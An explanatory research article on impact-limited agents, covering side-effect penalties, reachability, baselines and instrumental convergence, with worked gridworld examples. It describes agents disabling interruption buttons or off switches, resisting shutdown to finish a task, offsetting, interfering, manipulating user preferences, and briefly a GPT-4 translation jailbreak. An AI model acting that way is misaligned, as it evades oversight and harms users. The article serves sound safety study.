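# Side-effect avoidance and instrumental convergence in impact-limited agents

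## Why limit an agent's impact, and why the limit might fail

An impact-limited agent is an artificial agent whose objective or decision rule is meant to keep its effects on the world small, reversible or precedented, without relying on physical containment or a list of everything it must leave alone. The idea comes from AI safety research, and it is useful because nobody knows how to write an objective that covers everything people care about. A capable agent with an incomplete objective can do great damage to whatever the objective omits, but the omissions would matter less if the agent changed little.

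An impact limit might fail because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Gathering resources and preventing a shutdown have large effects that are often hard to reverse. The limit therefore has to hold when the agent would gain most by overriding it.

### What a task reward leaves out

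*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented the side-effects problem to machine-learning researchers with the example of a robot that moves a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the quickest route. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and no designer can foresee everything of this kind. An objective that covers only the box gives no weight to the rest of the room, so an agent that optimises it will accept major disruption there for a tiny gain on the task.

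Amodei and colleagues expect random disruption to do more harm than good on average, because the present state of things may already reflect what people prefer. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, build on this idea by splitting the true reward into a part for the task and a part for the environment. Designers can write the first part fairly easily, since they built the agent for that task. The second part has to cover everything else. A penalty on large changes approximates it only coarsely, because some large changes are neutral or welcome.

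Some tasks require irreversible changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes and that its task does not require. The robot can walk around the vase and lose a little time, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible change would protect the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalize impact instead of prohibiting it.

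### The price of a vase

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one time step, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as step to the left, and it leads to each possible next state with some probability. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state on. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step, which has the same effect as if the agent were off.

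Suppose the robot earns 10 on reaching the far side of the room, with γ = 0.9. The route through the vase takes four steps and the detour takes six. If the first step carries no discount, the short route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the detour 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. The robot breaks the vase because the short route is worth 1.39 more.

An impact penalty changes the sum. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent now receives at each step

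r(s, a) − β · d(s⁺; s′)

where r is the task reward for action a in state s, s⁺ is the state that results, s′ is the *baseline* state used for comparison, d measures how far the two lie apart, and β is the weight on impact. Most published proposals fit this form, according to Lindner and colleagues, so a designer has to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation and a weight.

Let d equal 1 at the step where something breaks and 0 at every other step, and let the vase break at the second step. The short route is now worth 7.29 − 0.9β, so the robot prefers the detour once β exceeds 1.54. Now suppose the same agent has to make an omelette, again in four steps for a reward of 10. The eggs break at the second step, where d is 1, and no detour avoids this. The agent prefers cooking to a string of no-ops if β is below 8.1. With any β between 1.54 and 8.1, the agent therefore avoids breaking the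 vase but still makes the omelette.

A smaller reward can eliminate this gap. If the omelette earns 1.5 instead of 10, the cook gives up at a weight of about 1.2, but the vase remains in danger up to 1.54, so no single weight gives the right behaviour in both rooms.

### Comparison with a world without the AI

The idea of an AI with modest ambitions predates these small models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "domesticity" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), he proposes to motivate a system "to confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". He reasoned that designers might be able to specify good conduct in one narrow situation even if they could not specify it for the world at large.

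In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) tried to turn that wish into a definition, with very powerful systems in mind. They point out that the goal "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet. Their AI maximises U = u − μR, where u is the utility of the task, R the penalty for impact and μ the weight on that penalty. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no success at the task can outweigh unlimited disruption.

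Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the activation signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if the world given X closely resembles the world given ¬X.

Resemblance is hard to define, because every action moves particles and the differences compound. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a method they call "twenty billion questions". It describes the world by a huge list of unrelated, fairly coarse quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each possible set of values, the AI estimates the probability given X and given ¬X. The penalty R is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all the sets.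 Because R compares probabilities, it does not penalize accidents that no one could foresee. For example, if the AI serves apricots to a capricious voter and this tips a very close election, the impact still counts as low, since many other small things could have tipped it.

The method has a weakness, which the two philosophers concede in a footnote. An extremely powerful AI could take control of the world, the outcome the penalty is meant to prevent, and keep the penalty low by setting every quantity on the list to whatever value it liked. The method therefore has to detect the AI's progress toward control before control is within reach.

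They also worry about how to set μ, the weight on the impact penalty. The obvious procedure is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the AI might stay useless through a million reductions and become dangerous at the next. There may even be no safe setting, because news that the AI had acted could influence economic policy or the future of AI research, and then every action would have a large impact.

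Sometimes people need a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid on course for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, so they use two. One computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so a correct coordinate has no important effect. But both AIs are actually running, and with both coordinates correct, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other, but it shows that an agent can help cause an event without having any reason to cause it.

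Other baselines also have problems. Amodei and colleagues noted that penalizing distance from the initial state would make the agent resist all change, including natural processes and other people's actions. Comparing against a passive policy avoids this, but passivity can cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a car on a highway.

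### Why the forbidden effects may be the useful ones

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the convergence argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. The paper describes drives toward self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro expects these drives in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript published on his website, he gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so it has reason to prevent the unplugging. Extra matter and energy would also help it play chess, as they help with nearly anything.

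Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis more carefully. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

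The argument also applies to agents far short of superintelligence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy warehouse in which it follows from arithmetic. The agent receives 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, for at most 100 steps. Its path crosses a tile that stops it half the time and holds it there until the end. A button slightly out of the way disables the interruption but carries no reward of its own. If the agent ignores the button and takes the direct route of n steps, it gets 50 − n half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −25 − n/2. If it goes by way of the button, which takes m steps, it gets 50 − m. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher average reward whenever m is at most 75, as it is in so small a warehouse.

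Breaking the vase raised the value of the robot's best plan by less than a quarter, whereas pressing the button turns an expected loss into a gain. A weight that easily protects vases may therefore be far too small to protect an off switch, unless the measure d rates pressing a button as a much greater impact than breaking a vase. Physically, pressing a button is a very slight event. Amodei and colleagues noticed this kind of mismatch in *empowerment*, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit to the agent's empowerment.

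Giving an agent a modest task does not by itself remove the problem. Bostrom observes that an agent that has to make 32 paperclips can, once it has made them, spend further resources on checking the count, then on checking the check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Arbital's *Low impact* introduces the subject with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which the broomsticks may similarly overfill their cauldron to be as certain as possible that it is full. In the online reading group *Superintelligence 14*, one participant was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity easier to achieve than a direct specification of values, given what he had shown about such modest goals.

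Bostrom's own wording allows a reply, though. The paperclip agent expands without limit only if expansion has no relevant downside for it, and an impact penalty is such a downside. He also grants that a superintelligence without rivals might forgo a technology because one of its final values required it to. The thesis covers a wide range of goals, and the designers of impact-limited agents are trying to find goals outside that range.

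Omohundro doubted that an added aversion would help. He argued that if a system were given a revulsion against altering its own code, the revulsion "just becomes a problem to solve", and the system might build proxy agents to run the computations it cannot run itself. This is a serious objection to an aversion to one kind of act. It has less force against a penalty on outcomes, because the penalty also applies to damage done by a proxy if the impact measure registers it, which depends on the measure's design.

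It is also unclear how strong the convergent pressure is in practice. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, distinguishes the weak claim that an AI could end up with these drives from the strong claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence for the weak claim. Recent tests of language models fit that assessment. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten models on seven tasks. Two Gemini models showed instrumental behaviour in 57 of 336 runs (about 17 per cent), and the other eight models did so in 29 of 1,344 (about 2 per cent). These were not impact-limited agents, and the rates are weak evidence about far more capable systems, but they count against treating convergence as a law that holds for every agent.

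### Goal, means or by-product

The vase, the eggs and the button differ in a way that matters for any impact limit. Put a rubber vase in the robot's path and the robot takes the same route for the same reward. The breakage contributed nothing to the objective, so it was a by-product. The eggs are another matter, since an unbroken egg yields no omelette, and so is the button, since a working interruption mechanism costs the agent half its runs. Those effects are means: the agent brings them about because they help. (A formal definition needs more than this substitution test.)

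A badly chosen penalty can also turn an effect into a goal, something the objective itself rewards. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that is penalized for its potential influence over its surroundings. Such an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later, because losing that option reduces its penalty.

For each design, we therefore ask whether an effect that the objective or decision rule discourages can still occur as a goal, a means or a by-product. A proof that a robot has no reason to break the vase would rule out the first two, but the robot could still break it as a by-product by walking into it.

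## When an effect is a means and when it is a by-product

Philosophers distinguish means from by-products in the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Under the doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it, a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The usual illustration compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, but the tactical bomber may be justified if the target is important enough and he keeps the deaths as few as he can.

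The designer of an impact limit wants to prevent the deaths in both cases. For that purpose, the useful part of the doctrine is its factual question of whether the deaths helped the plan, and even this can be hard to answer. The terror bomber may object that he only needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead. If they all turned up alive after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may really be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad one close beside it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution.

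### A path from decision to utility

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave the factual question a mathematical form. A *causal influence diagram* has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility (the quantity it maximises) and a node for each other variable. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and they never form a loop. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if its decision can change its utility by way of X. More exactly, for every optimal policy there must be some alternative action a such that

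E[U_{X_a}] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's utility when it follows the optimal policy. U_{X_a} is its utility when it still follows that policy but X takes the value it would have had under a. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through X affects utility.

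An example from the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) has three nodes: the posts that a website recommends, the user's opinion of pandas, and the number of clicks. The recommender picks five posts, and the user either clicks a link to reach each one or leaves the site. The user clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and a link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest.

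Five cat posts earn an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ = 0.97 clicks. Five panda posts earn 5 × 0.4 = 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. We can test for the incentive by keeping the panda posts but holding the user's opinion where the cat posts would have left it. The average then falls to 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ = 0.66. Because this differs from 2, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinion.

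*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram admits such an incentive over a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such path, no choice of probabilities or rewards can create the incentive. Even with a path, whether the incentive exists depends on those values. For example, if fondness for pandas had no effect on clicking, the recommender would have no reason to encourage it.

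The diagram for the robot and the vase is different. The robot's choice of route affects both the vase and the reward, but no arrow runs from the vase to the reward. The robot therefore has no instrumental control incentive over the vase, but it still breaks the vase. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses the broader term *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence is useful or just a side effect.

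An impact penalty adds the missing arrow from the state of the vase to the robot's utility. The robot now loses β when the vase breaks, so it has an instrumental control incentive over the vase and a reason to keep it whole. If the penalty measures distance from the initial state, the robot may also have a reason to stop other people from moving the vase. An impact penalty gives an agent a stake in every variable that the penalty measures, so it doesn't make the agent indifferent to its surroundings.

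### Which outcome the agent is after

An incentive over a variable does not specify which value the agent wants it to take. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore define the intention to cause a particular outcome. Suppose an agent chose action a, which caused outcome o, over some alternative a′. The agent intended o if a′ would have been just as good for it had a′ also been guaranteed to cause o. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire for the money even if the car were certain to burn without it.

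The substitution test for means becomes more exact if we guarantee the effect whichever route the agent takes and check whether its choice changes. If the vase is guaranteed to break even when the robot takes the detour, the robot still prefers the short route, so the breakage was no part of its reason. In the toy warehouse with the off switch, if the interruption is guaranteed to be disabled on either route, the direct route earns 50 − n and the route past the button earns 50 − m. Since n is smaller than m, the agent now takes the direct route and leaves the button alone, which shows that it had pressed the button in order to disable the interruption.

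Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. The formal definition handles this with a set of outcomes Y, and requires

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π}]

where π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ is an alternative. On the right, the agent follows π̂, but the outcomes in Y are those that π would have produced. No smaller set may satisfy the inequality. This last condition excludes the newsletter, because the three benefits are enough without it. (The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome only in some chance circumstances.)

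The test partly resolves the terror bomber problem. If the enemy believes people have died because they have in fact died, guaranteeing the deaths would also produce the belief, and the bomber would have no need to bomb. The deaths are therefore a means. But if the enemy infers the deaths only from the sound of the explosions, deaths without explosions would not help the bomber, so they are a by-product. A modeller can see this difference only by giving the deaths and the belief separate nodes, so part of the problem remains in the choice of variables.

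Ward and colleagues prove that the path criterion for the instrumental control incentive also applies to intention. They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. A decision can also be an actual cause of an outcome in that model without the agent causing it intentionally, as in the example of Alice's car.

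Another proposed test uses only the agent's behaviour. Researchers fix an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes course. In the video game CoinRun, one agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for the run. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

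The test can mislead, though. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably led to the refusal by making the subject of the text more obvious. Taken at face value, however, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

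### Cutting the path

If an incentive depends on a path, a designer can try to remove the path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for *delicate* variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs.

Their agent evaluates each action a by the utility it would yield if the delicate variable Z behaved as it would have under some default action ā. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of U_{a, Z_ā}. The agent gets credit for the action's effects along every path that avoids Z, but not for effects that pass through Z. In the diagram for this objective, no directed path leads from the decision to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

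Let Z be the user's opinion of pandas, and let the cat posts be the default. The recommender now scores five panda posts at 0.66 clicks instead of 2, so it shows cats. But suppose the user initially likes pandas a little more and clicks on a panda link with probability 0.6.

| Posts shown | Average clicks | Average clicks with the user's original opinion held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
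| Five panda posts, initial chance of a click 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, initial chance of a click 0.6 | 3.00 | 1.38 |

With the higher initial chance, the recommender prefers pandas even when it gets no credit for changing the user's mind. The change in the user's opinion is then a by-product rather than a means. It is just as large as it would be under a recommender that aimed to cause it, and the user could not tell the two cases apart.

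Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method in a small puzzle. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1 and the short path 10, and the agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the short one. When this agent had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, benefiting from an effect it had no reason to cause. It also has no reason to be careful near the river, because the objective makes it indifferent to the person's position.

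Unlike an impact penalty, which gives the agent a reason to protect the vase but may also lead it to interfere, the path-specific objective gives the agent no reason either to interfere with the delicate variable or to protect it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can show that a variable is unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove.

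The second experiment had an unstable variable. It simulated a content recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but they did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people what they already liked.

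Armstrong and Gorman argue that the method can even fail to remove the manipulation. They imagine a game company whose AI matches new players with stronger opponents. A player who loses to someone with a showy, expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys it. To remove the incentive to manipulate players, the designer tells the AI to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed. But the player also learns from the match how to fight with a mace. The new ranking and the new skill always appear together in the data, so the AI has no examples of what a player with only the new skill would buy. It may learn to predict the purchase from the skill, in which case it still promotes the mace.

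Members of the team behind the original method replied that they had never meant the absence of the incentive to guarantee the absence of influence, and they added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to clarify this. Their reply answers the complaint about ordinary side effects, but it doesn't fully answer the mace example, where the AI behaves as if it were manipulating the ranking because its model cannot separate the ranking from the skill. The path criterion holds for the designer's diagram, which the agent may not be able to learn from data alone.

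Over longer horizons, the recommendations may also affect how often the user visits, which affects later opinions and also directly affects later clicks. Computing the objective then requires the number of visits to have its real value for the clicks and its default value for the opinions at the same time. No experiment can do this, so beyond a single step designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

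### Causes at the end of a long chain

Researchers usually use structural causal models to define what an agent has caused, as opposed to what it intended. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the world with variables and equations that each give the value of one variable in terms of others. Roughly, C is an *actual cause* of E if both happened, E would not have happened without C, and C contains nothing superfluous. When checking whether E would have happened without C, one may hold some other variables fixed.

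Being allowed to hold facts fixed matters when something else was about to produce the same effect. Suppose the robot breaks the vase a minute before a cat would have knocked it over. An hour later, the vase would be broken with or without the robot, so a penalty that compares the world at that point with one where the robot did nothing does not count the breakage as an impact. But the cat never touched the vase. If we hold that fact fixed and have the robot take the detour, the vase survives, so the robot caused the breakage.

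The definition does not limit the time between cause and effect. Suppose an agent lights a fuse at step 0 that sets off an explosion at step 10. Let D = 1 if the agent lights the fuse, F₁ = D, F₂ = F₁ and so on up to F₁₀, the explosion. Setting D to 0 makes every later variable 0, so lighting the fuse is an actual cause of the explosion. This would still be true with a thousand equations in between.

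The first event in a chain of causes doesn't always cause the last, however. A leak may start a pump that keeps the floor dry, but the leak doesn't cause the floor to be dry, because the floor would have been dry without the leak.

Suppose an agent's action causes an event only if the event happens at the next step and would not have happened after a no-op. If the agent lights a fuse at step 0 and the explosion comes at step 10, none of its actions causes the explosion, because by step 9 the explosion will follow whether or not the agent acts. An impact penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each state with the one that would have followed a no-op, can miss delayed effects in the same way unless the designer adds inaction rollouts, which simulate futures in which the agent does nothing further.

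An analysis that considers only the next step can also miss that an effect is a means. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. It acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, and it intends all of these because each helps it deliver the coffee. None of them needs to bring a reward at the next step. The time horizon also matters when interpreting Cohen and Hutter's definition of an event as "possibly instrumentally useful" to their pessimistic agent.

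A diagram with a single decision can represent such plans if the modeller treats the agent's whole policy as one choice, but Everitt and colleagues note that it then no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. Holding all the other decisions fixed avoids this problem, but real policies adapt. Their example is a learning system in which an *actor* chooses actions to get a good score from a *critic*, while the critic learns to predict the reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get reward, although the single-decision test detects no such incentive.

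An event that comes after the agent's last reward cannot help it earn any reward, because influence runs only forward along the arrows. (The expectation of the event might help, as when someone makes a threat, but the expectation comes earlier and has its own node.) If the agent that lights the fuse collects its last reward at step 5, it has no instrumental control incentive over the explosion at step 10. The agent may have lit the fuse for the light, in which case the explosion that destroys the building is a by-product.

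## Irreversible effects measured by reachability

An impact penalty must quantify how much an effect matters. A designer who can't list everything of value can instead measure what the agent can no longer bring about. For example, a robot that opens a door can close it again in one step, but if it breaks a vase, no sequence of actions will make the vase whole again.

Krakovna and colleagues turn this idea into a quantity called *reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

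R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a separate discount factor, at most 1. If y is three steps away and γ_r = 0.9, the reachability is 0.9³ = 0.73. A state that the agent can never get to has reachability 0, and every state has reachability 1 from itself. If γ_r is 1, time makes no difference, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can get to y at all.

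The simplest penalty of this kind is *unreachability*:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. With γ_r = 0.9, a door that the agent can close in one step costs 0.1 and a broken vase costs 1. With γ_r = 1, the open door costs nothing. Earlier work on safe exploration, which tries to keep a robot out of trouble while it learns by trial and error, had used a similar rule: the robot avoids any action that would make it too hard to return to its starting state.

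### One vase or a hundred

Unreachability can't exceed 1, and breaking a single vase already brings it there, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the agent's penalty. The problem is worst when the task itself requires an irreversible action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a cook with such an objective would be penalized as much for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire.

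The Box environment, one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, presents the problem of irreversible effects as a small puzzle. A box stands between the agent and a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. The quickest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Researchers now give the same puzzle to language-model agents, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). In the second paper, the quick route earns 45 points and the longer one earns 43. A hidden score that includes the harm is 35 for the quick route and 43 for the longer one.

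Pushing the box to the right is irreversible too. The agent can push the box back to its old place, but the agent then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent takes the quicker one.

To distinguish the two routes, Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

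The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is the loss in reachability of x when the agent is in s instead of s′. States that have become easier to reach contribute zero. In the Box environment, pushing the box into the corner incurs a larger penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

Their worked example has two vases and an agent that can break them. The four possible states are both vases whole, only vase 1 whole, only vase 2 whole, and both broken. Let γ_r be 1. From the state with both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks vase 1, it can reach only the states with only vase 2 whole and with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks vase 2 as well, it has lost three, and the penalty is 3/4.

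Now suppose that vase 2 is broken in the baseline, but in the actual state vase 2 is whole and vase 1 is broken. The agent can reach two states, as many as from the baseline, so a penalty based on the change in the number of reachable states would be zero. Relative reachability compares the states one by one. The agent can no longer reach the state in which only vase 1 is whole, so the penalty is 1/4, and vase 2 being whole does not reduce it.

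Under this measure, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is larger than the penalty for breaking one, but the difference is small. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states, and breaking k vases puts a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of them out of reach. The first broken vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent whose task required it to break nine vases would have almost no reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which could help. For example, if only the states with exactly one whole vase counted, each of a hundred breakages would add 1/100. But someone would then have to know that the vases matter, and the measure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

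Outside gridworlds, a real agent never returns to exactly the same state, so by the strict definition almost everything it does is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also define a version that gives the agent partial credit of e^(−δ) for being in a state at distance δ from the target. The designer has to choose how to measure distance, which determines which differences matter.

### How the baseline creates new means

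In the vase examples so far, nothing changed unless the agent acted. When other people and processes also change things, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The *starting state* is the state in which the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if only the agent's last action were replaced with a no-op.

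Their Sushi environment shows the problem with comparing the present to the starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it. An agent that compares the present to the starting state is penalized for this loss, although the diner caused it, and can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away, which is called *interference*. Without the penalty, the agent would gain nothing by taking the dish, so the penalty itself creates the instrumental reason to do so.

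Ordinary software can cause the same kind of harm when it restores an earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, edited a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the copy saved before the first edit. This erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. In a database test, removing a table that a tool had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a penalty on distance from the starting state would have been zero even though the row was lost. These were scripted tests rather than choices by a penalized agent.

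The inaction baseline removes the reason to take the sushi, since the diner eats it in the baseline too, but it creates another problem. In the Vase environment of Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With discounted reachability, the agent is penalized for the few steps it would need to reach the state with the broken vase. If it needs three steps and γ_r = 0.99, unreachability is 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03. This is small, but the agent has already collected its 50 and has no more reward to gain, so it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. This behavior is called *offsetting*. A smaller weight β doesn't prevent it, because any positive penalty exceeds a reward of zero.

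The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, at the step that earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the unbroken vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts this baseline because it penalizes a single action only once and doesn't penalize inaction. The baseline handles delayed effects less well. Even with inaction rollouts, an agent that had to open a door has no reason to go back and close it before the wind does damage. Flo, summarizing the problem for the Alignment Newsletter, described a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

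Both inaction baselines can hide side effects because inaction can do harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. Versions of the penalty that count gains as well as losses would also penalize the agent for keeping the car on the road. Following the road would be a better default, but it makes sense only for driving. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline is unsafe if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. Experts can write a safe default policy for some tasks, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

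### Which combinations failed

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with three measures of deviation: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Attainable utility replaces the reachability of states with the reward the agent could earn under a set of other reward functions. For most measures, they tried both γ_r = 0.99 and γ_r = 1. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also compared counting only losses with counting all changes. The stepwise versions included inaction rollouts.

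The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. Scores, averaged over 20 random seeds, ranged from 0 for the harmful behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. The table lists the environments where each combination failed.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
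|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, though only some of the time when counting only losses | None |

Unreachability passes the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline simply because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty therefore stays at 1 and gives the agent no reason to take the dish or to leave it.

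An agent with no penalty scores 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, but several penalties lower the score to 0, so the penalty causes the harm in these two environments. Of the three environments, only Box has a side effect for the penalty to prevent, and the unpenalized agent scores 0 there.

The failures are better evidence than the successes because the penalty weights were chosen using information a real designer would not have. For each penalty and environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden performance function, which reflected the designer's true preferences. A penalty that failed did so even at the best of these weights, while a success shows only that a good weight exists. The agents also had a perfect model of what a no-op would do. In a separate test with an off switch, the agent disabled the switch when it used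 the inaction baseline with the versions of relative reachability that count only losses.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The 2020 paper derives a similar method from a reason why side effects matter at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If the robot breaks the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary reward for being able to carry out future tasks. In its basic form it is

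r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

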